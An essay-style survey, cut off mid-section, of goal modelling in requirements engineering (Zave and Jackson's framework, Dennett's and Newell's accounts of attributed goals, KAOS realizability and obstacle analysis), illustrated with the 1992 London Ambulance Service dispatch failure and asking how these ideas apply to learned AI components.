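# Goal models in requirements engineering and what they teach about modelling the intentions of AI systems

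## Background: requirements, goals and ways of describing a machine

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out and stating what a system must achieve in its surroundings, before and while engineers build it. Engineers often record this in a goal model, a graph that links high-level goals to the lower-level goals that would satisfy them. A goal states something that the system, or someone in it, should bring about, keep true or avoid. Since the late 1980s, software engineers have drawn goal models in which people, devices and programs each have their own goals and rely on one another. The main methods are KAOS, in which designers assign goals to components as responsibilities; i* (read "i-star"), in which analysts attribute goals to actors from outside; and Tropos, which keeps goals in the running program. All three date from a time when programmers wrote the rules that most software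 followed. Much software now gets its behaviour from training on data, and people commonly describe it by what it is "trying to do", in language similar to that of goal models.

### The machine and its surroundings

On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service put a new computer-aided dispatch system into full live use. *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* (The Independent, 1993) described 48 hours of chaos in which calls disappeared, more than one ambulance turned up at the same incident, and others took several hours to arrive. The official inquiry found that the software was unfinished and insufficiently tested. According to BTW Media's summary of the inquiry, the computer did not technically fail on those first two days, but it worked from unreliable data about where ambulances were and what they were doing, and changes in the control room had removed the paper and the human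 checks that staff had used to correct mistakes. The system did crash on 4 November, because of a minor programming error. *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) draws separate conclusions about the dispatch system and about management and operations. The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that the inquiry had found "a series of failures on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

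Someone with only the program to read could work out which vehicle it would pick from a given table of positions, but not whether the table matched where the vehicles actually were, whether a crew would act on the order, or how long a patient can wait. What the program should do depends mostly on these facts outside the program.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, built a vocabulary for requirements in the 1990s. Their definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* condenses for students, separate the machine that engineers will build from the environment, the part of the world that matters to the project. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to be true of the environment. A specification describes the behaviour wanted of the machine, in a form that programmers can implement directly. A domain property (Zave and Jackson's term is "domain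 knowledge") is a fact about the environment that is true regardless of what the machine does. Jackson's practical test for a specification is whether the implementer can build the machine from it without knowing anything more about the environment.

The three fit together in one formula. Write R for the requirement, S for the specification and K for the domain properties. The engineers have done their job when

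K, S ⊢ R

that is, when R follows logically from K and S together. Neither is normally enough alone.

In a much simplified dispatch system, let the requirement R be that an ambulance reaches every emergency within a set time. Let the specification S be that, for each call, the program sends an order to the nearest vehicle that its records list as free. To show that S achieves R, an engineer has to rely on K: the records match the real positions and states of the vehicles, crews obey orders, and a free vehicle is always close enough. Now suppose that an ambulance has broken down but the records still list it as free, and the program sends it. The program has met S, but no ambulance arrives. Testing the program against S would never reveal the fault, because the fault is in K, so the engineers have to look outside the program to find it. They could then improve the radio links so that K becomes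 true, or rewrite S so that the program tries another vehicle when a crew does not acknowledge the order within a minute.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) applies the method to a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. It first lists the events of interest: a visitor inserts a coin, pushes the barrier to its halfway position, or enters the zoo, and the turnstile receives a signal to lock or unlock. The zoo's first requirement is that entries never exceed payments. Payments and entries need not alternate, since a teacher may want to pay for a whole class at once. This requirement is not yet a specification, because the machine cannot detect an entry. The machine can detect coins and control the lock, but visitors control whether coins are inserted.

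Two domain properties bridge the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. And nobody can push a locked barrier. If the machine keeps the barrier locked whenever pushes have caught up with coins, then

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the requirement holds. The specification now mentions only events that the machine can detect or cause, and the machine can apply it on the basis of what has already happened. But the two properties are claims about a piece of metal, and observation could prove them false. If two visitors in a row could push before either had entered, the first would fail, and the argument with it.

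The zoo also wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. Jackson and Zave pointed out that no machine could strictly guarantee this, since a police cordon might be in the way. They therefore required only that the machine not prevent paid visitors from entering. Much of requirements work consists of weakening what the customer wants into something that a component can guarantee.

The analysis could start with the zoo's broader aims instead of entries and coins. The zoo presumably wants a turnstile because it wants income, and Jackson and Zave noted that one could go on to ask whether the developers might recommend free entry or selling the land. Their answer was to fix the subject matter at the start by listing the events. Goal models include more of the higher goals. An analyst asks why a goal matters to find the goal above it, and how to achieve it to find the goals below, as van Lamsweerde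 explained in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001). The higher goals usually need several parties to cooperate. In van Lamsweerde's example, safe rail transport takes on-board controllers, a tracking system, station computers and passengers. Once the goals are small enough for one party to handle alone, somebody has to assign each one to a party, and engineers then begin to speak of a component as having a goal.

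Jackson and Zave's work gives a reason to be careful with that way of speaking. They sorted descriptions of the environment into two grammatical moods, "optative" for what people wish to be true and "indicative" for what is true regardless of the machine. They deliberately did not mark the mood in a description's wording, because the wishes become facts once a successful system is in place, and every sentence would then need rewriting. So "nobody enters without paying" can express a wish or state a fact, and the reader has to work out which from the context. "The dispatch program has the goal of sending the nearest ambulance" is ambiguous in the same way.

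### Stances and the knowledge level

On the indicative side, the standard account of what it means to describe a machine by its goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers how someone might predict a chess computer's moves. Someone taking the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which for a computer is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Someone taking the design stance works from what the parts and the program are for, and assumes that nothing is broken. Someone taking the intentional stance supposes that the computer has certain goals and information, works out the most rational move, and predicts that the computer will make it.

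Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance and its repairman the physical stance, and one person can switch between them without contradiction. In the ambulance service, a technician examining a dead radio link would take the physical stance, a programmer reading the allocation routine the design stance, and a driver guessing where the computer will send her next the intentional stance. A design-stance prediction goes wrong when a part malfunctions, while an intentional-stance prediction can go wrong even when every part works, if the design is poor. Dennett thought the intentional stance worth that risk because, by 1971, the best chess computers were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance.

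The design stance depends on what a part is for, so it matters whose purpose counts. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) showed two ways to spell out the stance: one involves also taking the intentional stance towards the agent who designed the thing, and the other does without a designer's intentions. The difference seldom matters for an ordinary program, because the people who gave the part its purpose also wrote it, but it matters more when the part was not written by the people who gave it its purpose.

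Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that the intentional stance is useful for people, animals and chess computers because it yields predictions that are often not practically available in any other way. He was answering an obvious objection, that the stance can be applied too easily. His example was the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replied that this description adds no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs and desires to match. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or decline it, he argued, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

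The reply still leaves it rather unclear what an attributed goal is about. In Dennett's example, we can say that a thermostat wants the room warmer, but the same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. The description becomes more definite as a device gains more ways of sensing and acting on its surroundings. Dennett allowed that even then, two rival sets of beliefs and desires might predict a system's behaviour about equally well, and there might be no further fact about which set is correct.

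Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, arrived at a similar idea from computer engineering. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to the program, which he called the symbol level. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposes another level above these, where a system is described as an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can act. The agent's behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action open to it would achieve one of its goals, it will choose that action. The description leaves out how the agent stores its knowledge or works out what to do. An observer can therefore predict the agent's behaviour by taking on its goals, looking at the same surroundings and asking what to do next.

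This kind of description cannot always determine what an agent will do, a limitation Newell called "radical incompleteness". He illustrated it with Frank Stockton's story of a princess who knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and who must signal to her lover which door to open. Even a full account of what she knows and wants does not determine which door she picks. Newell held that whole ranges of behaviour are like this, and that explaining them requires a description at the symbol level.

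Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, with one large difference. Dennett's stances belonged to the observer, whereas Newell claimed that the knowledge level really exists, as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out wrong. *True Believers* narrows that gap, since Dennett insists there that the patterns are real whether or not anyone looks for them. More important for engineers, both accounts allow one to attribute a goal to a system without finding that goal anywhere inside it. Yu adopted this idea directly in i*. In *Towards an Agent-Oriented Approach for Requirements Engineering in the Digital Era* (2023), he cites both men as inspiration for the i* actor, which he describes as an external characterisation of a thing, independent of how it is built.

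### Three meanings of "the component has a goal"

An assigned goal is one that designers make a component responsible for, as in "the dispatch program must send the nearest free ambulance to each call." This is a statement of what the component ought to do, so it is still true if the program fails to meet it by sending the wrong vehicle. Showing that it is false would require evidence about people's decisions, such as a design document that leaves the choice of vehicle to a human dispatcher.

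An attributed goal is one that somebody ascribes to a thing to describe or predict it, without making any claim about its inner workings. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, reports a chess programmer's complaint about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early. The attribution would be false if the queen did not usually come out early, and useless if it predicted nothing beyond what a plainer description did, as when someone says that a lectern wants to stay put.

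An implemented goal is a data structure that a program uses to choose actions. An example is the claim that "the navigation unit stores the hospital as its destination, and its route search picks turns that lead there." Checking this claim requires inspecting the program. The claim is false if there is no such record, or if someone can change the record without changing the turns.

A machine can easily have one of these kinds of goal without another. The chess program had the attributed goal without an implemented one, and presumably nobody had assigned it. The turnstile software has the assigned job of keeping entries from exceeding payments, and it can do this with two counters and a rule for the lock, without storing any goal about payment. In the simplified dispatch system, the designers assign the goal of sending the nearest free ambulance, but the program can only look for the nearest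 one according to its records.

Such gaps are usually manageable in hand-written software, because designers assign a goal, programmers write rules to meet it, and a puzzled observer can read the rules. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, so it has no hand-written rules to read. Suppose an ambulance service trains a model on past calls to rank new ones by urgency. The assigned goal is as clear as before, but the training rewards agreement with past rankings, which may reflect old habits as well as medical need. The result is a large set of numbers, none of them labelled "urgency". An observer can still attribute a goal to the model from its behaviour, but finding out whether it has an implemented goal, and which one, is a research problem.

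Two questions follow. The first is what makes a goal model usable by engineers, given that a goal can mean a duty, a prediction or a piece of data. The second is whether such a model still works when the behaviour is learned. Zave and Jackson's formula shows where the difficulty will arise. For a hand-written program, engineers can check that it meets S by reading and reasoning about the code, and the uncertain part is mostly K. For a learned component, the claim that it meets S also rests largely on observation, as did the claim in 1992 that the ambulances were where the records placed them.

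## KAOS: goals assigned to components as responsibilities (1987–2002)

KAOS is a method for breaking a system's broad aims into duties small enough for a single component to fulfil. The name stands for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", as van Lamsweerde and Letier explain in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (2003). In KAOS, an agent is any active component, whether human, device or program, that designers can make responsible for a goal. The method's developers worked out exactly when an agent can fulfil a goal, which limits the goals designers can sensibly assign to it.

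### From composite systems to KAOS

The notion of responsibility goes back to a 1987 article by Martin Feather, a software researcher, on the specification of composite systems. A composite system includes software and the people and devices around it. Each active part, or agent, may have some choice about what to do next. Letier and van Lamsweerde adopt Feather's sense of responsibility in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), where making an agent responsible for a goal means requiring it to restrict its behaviour so that the goal holds. The controller of the zoo turnstile, for example, is able to unlock the barrier at any moment, but once designers make it responsible for keeping entries from exceeding payments, it must keep the barrier locked whenever another entry would break that limit.

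Other parts of the method came from artificial intelligence, where researchers already broke goals into subgoals and associated them with agents. In the keynote *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice* (2004), van Lamsweerde writes that Feather was probably the first to define precisely what it means to assign goals when several agents act together.

The next step was to build a method around the idea. In *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation* (1991), Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde pointed out that early requirements work involves concepts that the finished formal specification usually leaves out, such as goals, agents and their responsibilities. They proposed using the goals to guide the building of the model. Later KAOS papers credit the same researchers' long 1993 article, *Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition*, with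 most of the method's basic vocabulary, including the main types of goal, the graph that links goals to subgoals, and the rule that analysts stop refining a goal once a single agent can take it on.

A KAOS model has four linked parts. The goal model holds the goals and their refinements, the object model describes the things the goals refer to, the agent model records who is responsible for what, and the operation model lists the actions agents perform.

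### Goals and their refinement

KAOS sorts goals by the behaviour they prescribe. An Achieve goal requires a condition to hold eventually, a Maintain goal requires it to keep holding, and an Avoid goal requires it never to hold. Matulevičius and Heymans (2005), in *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model*, list a further type, Cease, for a condition that must eventually stop holding. KAOS separates these from softgoals, which are aims such as "minimise costs" that have no sharp test of success. Analysts use softgoals to choose between designs and derive the system's operations from the other goals, as van Lamsweerde explains in *Requirements Engineering* (2008).

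Where a project needs precision, analysts write the goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. ◊Q means that Q holds in some future state, and ○Q that Q holds in the next state. The double arrow in P ⇒ Q means that in every future state, Q holds if P does. With ¬ for "not", the three main types look like this:

Achieve: P ⇒ ◊Q

Maintain: P ⇒ Q

Avoid: P ⇒ ¬Q

In 2001 van Lamsweerde illustrated three kinds of KAOS goal with trains. An Achieve goal requires a train on one block of track to eventually reach the next block. A Maintain goal requires a train to keep within the speed limit of its track segment. An Avoid goal requires that trains never collide. The formal notation is optional, and most of the roughly 20 industrial projects that had used KAOS by 2004 did no formal analysis.

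Refinement replaces a goal by subgoals that are together enough to satisfy it. In an AND-refinement, all the subgoals have to hold. An OR-refinement offers several alternative sets of subgoals, and satisfying any one set is enough. Each AND-refinement makes a claim that somebody can check, which van Lamsweerde calls a satisfaction argument:

{SubGoals, DomProps} ⊨ ParentGoal

DomProps are the domain properties, and ⊨ means that whenever everything on the left is true, the right-hand side is also true. This is Zave and Jackson's formula, applied at every level of the graph. An analyst can chain these arguments from the bottom up to show that small duties, taken together, achieve the top-level goal, such as safe transport.

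Each goal at the lowest level is assigned to one agent. If the agent is a program to be built, KAOS calls the goal a "requirement", a narrower use of the word than Zave and Jackson's and closer to their "specification". If the agent is a person or device in the surroundings, the goal is an "expectation". KAOS therefore divides Zave and Jackson's K into facts, called domain properties, and duties, called expectations. For example, nobody can push a locked barrier, and this is a domain property because no decision by the project team will change it. Ambulance crews can fail to obey orders, so their obedience is an expectation. Van Lamsweerde also says that the requirements, expectations and domain properties must be consistent, since any goal follows from a contradiction.

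Checking a refinement formally can reveal an overlooked subgoal. Suppose the goal is that a train on block b eventually reaches block b+1. An analyst might refine this into two subgoals, that the signal for the next block eventually turns to "go" and that a train with a "go" signal ahead eventually moves on. Van Lamsweerde compared this pair with a standard refinement pattern and found that a third subgoal was missing, that the train stays on block b until it reaches b+1. Without it, the train might leave the block some other way before the signal changes, and the second subgoal would no longer apply. With it, when the signal turns to "go", the train has either already reached b+1 or is still on b and will eventually move on. Researchers proved such patterns correct once, so analysts can reuse them without repeating the proof.

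The alternatives in an OR-refinement can divide the work among agents differently. To keep trains a safe distance apart, for example, a central system could calculate a safe speed and acceleration for each train and send commands that the on-board controllers obey. Alternatively, each train could receive the speed and position of the train ahead, and its own controller could calculate a safe acceleration. Either design satisfies the parent goal, provided the train in front doesn't stop suddenly, and van Lamsweerde notes that the second would make the system fully distributed. Deciding which agent is responsible for which goal is therefore a large part of deciding what system to build.

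### Agents and what responsibility requires of them

Letier and van Lamsweerde define an agent by its interface, its behaviour and its responsibilities. The interface lists the variables the agent monitors and the variables it controls. Several agents may monitor the same variable, but at most one may control it.

A transition system describes the agent's behaviour. It consists of the initial values that the agent's controlled variables may have and a "next state" relation. Given the full history of the variables the agent monitors and controls, the relation lists the values that the controlled variables may take next. At least one value is always permitted, and where there are several, the agent can choose among them.

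Their running example is a pump that controls the water level in a mine. A high-water sensor and a low-water sensor each monitor the actual water level and control a signal. The pump controller monitors the two signals and controls the pump's switch. It has no direct access to the water, or to the motor that the switch is supposed to start.

A run of an agent is an infinite sequence of system states that its transition system can generate. A history is any sequence of system states, and each goal permits some histories and rules out others. Write RUN(ag) for all the possible runs of an agent ag, and HIST(G) for all the histories that the goal G permits. The responsibility rule is then:

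if Responsible(ag, G), then RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G)

The symbol ⊆ means that every run of the agent is among the permitted histories. The agent must behave in such a way that the goal holds, whatever happens to the variables it does not control. Suppose the designers give the pump controller this goal:

HighWaterSignal = On ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On

They then have to design the controller so that, in every run, whenever the signal is on in one state, the switch is on in the next.

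Analysts attach conditions to operations to turn a duty into something a programmer can use. For the operation of moving a train, the domain conditions only describe what moving is: the train is in one place before and in another afterwards. The goal that doors stay closed while a train moves adds the required conditions that the doors are closed before and after the move. Matulevičius and Heymans explain that a required precondition marks the states in which the agent may perform an operation, and a required trigger marks the states in which it must do so at once. A goal assigned to an agent therefore becomes a set of permissions and obligations in the operation model.

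### Why the goal has to match the agent exactly

An agent can satisfy the responsibility rule in a useless way. Suppose the designers give the pump controller a goal about the water itself:

WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On

The controller cannot monitor the water level, but it can keep the switch on all the time. Every run then satisfies the goal, because the switch is always on after the water has been high. The responsibility rule permits this.

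Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore added a stricter test for deciding whether designers may assign the goal in the first place. A goal G is realizable by an agent if there is some transition system, using only the variables that the agent monitors and controls, for which

RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

Equality means that the agent must also be capable of every history that the goal permits. The goal about the water permits histories in which the water is low and the switch is off, so the controller must be able to leave the switch off sometimes. But since it cannot monitor the water, a rule that lets it leave the switch off when the water is low also lets it do so when the water is high, which breaks the goal. If the controller never leaves the switch off, it is stricter than the goal requires. No rule in terms of its own variables permits exactly the histories that the goal permits, so the goal is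 not realizable by the controller.

The goal about the high-water signal passes the test. The transition system needs one rule: if the signal is on in one state, the switch must be on in the next, and otherwise the switch may be in either position. The runs of this system are exactly the histories the goal permits. A third version, in which high water must lead to the motor running, fails because the controller monitors the signal rather than the water and controls the switch rather than the motor.

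The equality requires only that a suitable transition system exists. The controller that the engineers finally build does not have to meet it, and will usually be much stricter than any one of its goals because it has to satisfy several at once. Letier and van Lamsweerde contrast their definition with an earlier one for program specifications, by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, which required only inclusion.

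The stricter test also allows cautious designs. A mine owner who wants the pump to run day and night can make that the controller's goal, and the controller can realize it. The decision is then recorded in the model, where others can object to it, for example because of the electricity bill.

### Five ways in which a goal can fail to fit

Letier and van Lamsweerde proved that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. Checking these conditions replaces a search through every possible transition system, which nobody could carry out. For each condition, they also collected remedies, which they call tactics.

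| Condition | Meaning | Example | Typical remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | The goal refers to something that the agent cannot observe | An autopilot cannot observe whether the plane is moving on the runway | Add a sensor, and a goal that its signal be accurate |
| Lack of controllability | The goal constrains something that the agent cannot control | Patient-monitoring software cannot make a nurse attend to a patient | Find a milestone that the software can reach, from which another agent can take over |
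| Reference to the future | What the agent must do now depends on what happens later | A crossing gate must be open if no train will be in the crossing for a set time | Anticipate the event, or relax the timing |
| External unachievability | Outside conditions can make the goal impossible | No ambulance is free in the sector where an incident occurs | Add a goal that prevents those conditions, or make an exception for them |
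| Unbounded achievement | The goal sets no deadline | An alarm must sound eventually | Add a time limit |

Some goals that seem to be entirely about the present also fall under reference to the future. One example is "Whenever the train is moving, its doors are closed." A controller can respond to what it monitors only in the next state, so it cannot make the position of the doors depend on whether the train is moving at that same instant. Letier and van Lamsweerde call this a synchronization problem. One solution is to base the duty on the previous state instead.

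Unbounded achievement is also a problem, though less obviously, since a person could surely be responsible for doing something eventually. A transition system works one step at a time. If it lets the agent wait longer at every step, as the goal does, it also allows a run in which the agent waits forever, which the goal rules out. If it sets a deadline, it excludes late responses that the goal permits. Either way, the system's runs do not match the histories the goal permits. In practice, nobody could catch the agent in breach, because an agent that has done nothing has not yet violated the goal, however long others have waited.

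Reverse thrust on a landing aircraft shows how the remedies work in sequence. The designers want this:

MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

The autopilot cannot monitor whether the plane is moving on the runway. So the analyst adds an assumption that the plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning, and rewrites the goal in terms of the wheels. The autopilot cannot monitor the wheels directly either. A second refinement introduces a pulse from a sensor, and produces two goals that single agents can carry:

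WheelsPulseOn ⇔ WheelsTurning (for the wheel sensor)

WheelsPulseOn ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled (for the autopilot)

The double-headed arrow means that in every state the two sides are either both true or both false. The first goal is an accuracy goal, which requires one thing to accurately indicate another. The two goals and the assumption about the wheels together entail the original goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde admit that the assumption is too strong, because a plane can aquaplane on a wet runway. The sensor and the autopilot would then both meet their goals while the plane slid along without reverse thrust. Requiring goals to be realizable prevents their assignment to the wrong agent, but not reliance on a false assumption about the world.

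The theorem's list of five conditions is complete, but the catalogue of tactics is not guaranteed to be, because it comes from examples in the literature and industrial case studies. The paper reports that the catalogue let its developers build large goal graphs significantly faster than before, but gives no measurements.

### The London ambulance dispatcher

Letier and van Lamsweerde tried the tactics on the London Ambulance Service, using the inquiry report on the 1992 failure as their source. Their starting goal is that less than 3 minutes after every urgent call reporting an incident, the service mobilizes an available ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes.

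Three of the five conditions prevent this goal from being assigned to the dispatch software, even though the software is meant for dispatching ambulances. The software cannot observe where the incident is, where the ambulances are or whether they are free. It cannot control whether an ambulance sets off or where it goes, because the crew controls that. And if no free ambulance is close enough, the software cannot provide one.

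The analysts began with the location of the incident. Their tactic was to introduce a tracking object, a record inside the system that stands for something outside it. Here the record is an incident form, and the original goal splits into three:

- for every urgent call, somebody fills in an incident form within a set time f;
- the form gives the true location of the incident and the time of the call;
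- for every form, the service mobilizes a suitable ambulance to the location on the form, within 3 minutes of the call.

A new agent, the control assistant who takes the calls, becomes responsible for the first two goals. The software can read the form, so it no longer needs to observe the incident.

It still cannot mobilize anyone. The next tactic was to insert a milestone, an intermediate condition on the way to the target. Here the milestone is an allocation order issued to a suitable ambulance. One goal is then to issue the order within a time g of the form's completion, and another is to mobilize the allocated ambulance within a time h of the order. A program can issue the order, but mobilizing is up to the ambulance crew. The times f, g and h must add up to no more than 3 minutes to meet the original deadline, so a slow form leaves less time for the later steps.

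It is also possible that no ambulance is near enough. Because this is a safety goal, the analysts chose to prevent that situation instead of merely making an exception for it. They added a separate goal that every location always has an available ambulance within 11 minutes. The software's goal is then to allocate a suitable ambulance if there is one. The added goal is very demanding and depends more on the number of vehicles and crews than on programming. The model does not make that goal easier to satisfy, but it does keep the software from being answerable for a shortage of ambulances.

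One obstacle remained, which was that the software could not observe the real position and availability of the vehicles. The analysts used a tracking object again, this time a record for each ambulance, and derived three more goals:

- exactly one record tracks each ambulance;
- the record always agrees with the ambulance's true location and availability;
- for every incident form, the software allocates an ambulance that the records show as free and within 11 minutes of the scene, unless the records show none.

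The last of these goals is the first that the dispatch software can realize. Every variable in it is either a record the software can read or an order it can issue, there is a time limit, and the exception covers the case where no ambulance is available. The goal is much more modest than the one at the top of the graph, since it refers to forms and records instead of incidents and ambulances.

The goal of keeping the ambulance records accurate needs further refinement. Letier and van Lamsweerde list the candidates for a share of the responsibility: the ambulance staff, the radio operator, the mobile data terminals in the vehicles, the tracking system and the dispatch software itself. Zave and Jackson's formula included the accuracy of the records in K, but KAOS treats it as a goal, and the model is incomplete until responsibility for that goal is assigned. Unreliable ambulance data contributed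 to the failure of the real system in 1992, and Letier and van Lamsweerde write that such accuracy goals are often neglected and that this has contributed to many serious accidents.

Letier and van Lamsweerde knew where the problems had been when they drew the model, so the example is weak evidence that analysts using KAOS in 1991 would have prevented the failure. The tactics suggest where to look, but Letier and van Lamsweerde say that filling them in still takes creative thinking and knowledge of the domain. Somebody who had never heard of radio blackspots could assign the accuracy goal to the mobile data terminals and think the problem was solved.

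### Sensors, nurses and programs

By this stage a wheel sensor, a control assistant and a dispatch program all have goals. KAOS can treat them alike because it defines an agent by its variables, a relation between past and next states, and a list of responsibilities, and not by beliefs, desires or plans. Giving the wheel sensor the goal of keeping its pulse in step with the wheels specifies which behaviour counts as correct for it, whether or not it wants anything.

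In the patient-monitoring example, a nurse should attend when a patient's pulse leaves its safe range. The software cannot make that happen, so Letier and van Lamsweerde used an alarm as the milestone. The software has to raise an alarm at the patient's bed when the pulse is unsafe, and the nurse has to attend when there is an alarm. Both goals have the form P ⇒ ◊Q, with no deadline, so by the theorem neither the software nor the nurse, however conscientious, could strictly realize the assigned goal as written. An analyst would have to add a time limit to each goal.

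People and devices can do the same job in a model. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe a program in a nuclear power plant that must trigger safety injection, an emergency response to loss of coolant, when water pressure is low, except during normal start-up or cool-down. The program cannot observe which phase the plant is in. In one solution, a human operator has two buttons. The operator must press "block" when and only when the plant enters one of those phases, and "reset" when and only when it leaves. The program then overrides or enables safety injection according to the buttons. Like the autopilot's wheel sensor, the operator turns a state of the world that the program cannot observe into a signal that it can.

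KAOS does treat the software under development differently from other components, including people. A goal assigned to that software is a requirement, which developers can build it to meet. A goal assigned to the nurse, the operator or the wheel sensor (if the sensor is not part of the software under development) is an expectation, which the software cannot enforce. Van Lamsweerde writes that such assumptions will "hopefully" hold, thanks to things like organizational norms, regulations and physical laws. The distinction depends on what the project team can build rather than on which components have minds.

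Mental vocabulary does have a minor place in KAOS. Matulevičius and Heymans describe accuracy goals as concerning an agent's "beliefs" about its environment. Van Lamsweerde defines the same category without the word, as goals that software objects accurately reflect the state of the things they correspond to. This plainer definition is enough for the ambulance records, where the location in the record must equal the location of the vehicle, and mentioning beliefs would add nothing that an engineer could check.

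Van Lamsweerde mentions "wish" links, which analysts sometimes use when choosing an agent for a goal. The advice is to avoid assigning a goal to an agent whose wishes conflict with it. For example, an ambulance crew near the end of a long shift might be a poor choice for reporting its own availability, because an honest report could bring another call. This advice makes sense only if an agent can be assigned a goal without wanting it. A wish describes what an agent is inclined to do, so it belongs with attributed goals, and KAOS records it with a separate link from responsibility.

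An assignment still involves some factual claims, because realizability depends on what the agent can monitor and control, and designers can be wrong about that. If the nurses' station is out of earshot of the alarm, no nurse there can meet the goal of responding to it, and the designers have made a mistake. If the nurse hears the alarm and ignores it, the assignment was sound and the nurse has failed. Telling these two situations apart requires inspecting the agent's connections to its surroundings, but not a theory of what goes on inside the agent.

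For the same reason, a KAOS model gives little help in predicting what an agent will do. Realizability establishes only that some suitable behaviour exists. Programmers still have to write a program that behaves that way, and a hospital still has to train and supervise its nurses. The proof that the nuclear plant's safety goals hold assumes that the operator presses "block" at the right times and at no others. The operator's goal is realizable because the operator can see which phase the plant is in and can reach the button, but the operator can still press it at the wrong time.

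## Obstacles, adversaries and partly satisfied goals (1998–2012)

A goal model made only of refinements and assignments cannot represent agents that fail in their duties. In *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (1998) began to model such failures as obstacles, conditions under which a goal or an assumption fails. They took the term from Colin Potts, who had introduced it in 1995 to help find scenarios in which a goal is violated.

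They wanted analysts to look for obstacles before anyone designs the software, because programmers usually handle exceptions late, when the boundary between the program and its surroundings is already fixed. An analyst who learns early that crews ignore orders can still give the job to somebody else, while a programmer who learns it later can do little more than add a warning message.

### Deriving an obstacle from a goal

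The full definition appears in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000). Let G be a goal, or an assumption that the model relies on, and let Dom be the known domain properties. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

{O, Dom} ⊭ false

The first line means that G fails if O occurs. The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail", so the second line means that O is consistent with what the analysts know about the domain. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low. An analyst might propose an obstacle in which the pressure drops while the device is both running and starting up, and no alarm sounds. This obstacle would violate the goal, but the analyst can rule it out if the device can never be running and starting up at once.

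To find obstacles, the analyst negates the goal and works backwards through the domain properties. In the reverse-thrust example, the doubtful assumption is that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. Half of this assumption is

MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning

With ∧ for "and", its negation is

◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning)

This describes a failure without giving a cause. The analyst therefore asks what has to be true for the wheels to turn. They have to be out, nothing may be blocking them, and the plane must not be aquaplaning. The condition about aquaplaning is

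WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

which is logically equivalent to

Aquaplaning ⇒ ¬WheelsTurning

Aquaplaning is therefore enough to stop the wheels from turning, and the analyst can put it in place of "¬WheelsTurning" in the negated assumption:

◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)

The failure now has a cause that someone can address. Van Lamsweerde notes in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* that this obstacle occurred in a major landing accident at Warsaw airport.

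An "if and only if" assumption can also fail in the other direction. *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* (van Lamsweerde, 2012) gives the example of an automatic handbrake, which should release exactly when the driver wants to start. The designers make it release when the engine speeds up, assuming that this happens exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioning can also speed up the engine, and then the handbrake releases even though the driver hasn't pressed the accelerator.

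A set of obstacles is complete if the goal is sure to hold whenever none of them occurs. The three obstacles for the landing wheels are wheels that are not out, blocked wheels and aquaplaning. They form a complete set only if the wheels always turn when a plane moves on the runway without any of these problems. That is a claim about the domain, and Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness depends on what is known about the domain. An analyst who has never heard of aquaplaning cannot derive it by logic, but she will know to ask a pilot what else could stop the wheels from turning.

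Dalal Alrajeh and colleagues partly automated this search in 2012. In van Lamsweerde's account of their technique, one tool produces two sequences of events, one in which the goal fails and one in which it succeeds. A learning program then proposes a general condition that covers the failure and excludes the success. For example, from a run in which the dispatcher allocates an ambulance and the crew ignores the phone, the program proposes the obstacle "allocated and crew not responsive". A person picks among the proposals and adds any domain properties the tools lack, such as facts about phones and crews, and the cycle repeats until the set of obstacles is complete.

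Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested their techniques on the London Ambulance Service. They rebuilt its goal graph from the inquiry report, derived obstacles for each of the lowest-level goals, and compared these with what had gone wrong in October and November 1992. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred, as well as many that could have occurred but did not. Like the dispatcher example, this test was done with hindsight. The two researchers left the choice of which obstacles deserved attention to risk and cost-benefit analysis.

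### Ways of resolving an obstacle

If an obstacle is likely and serious enough, the analysts change the model. The main options are these:

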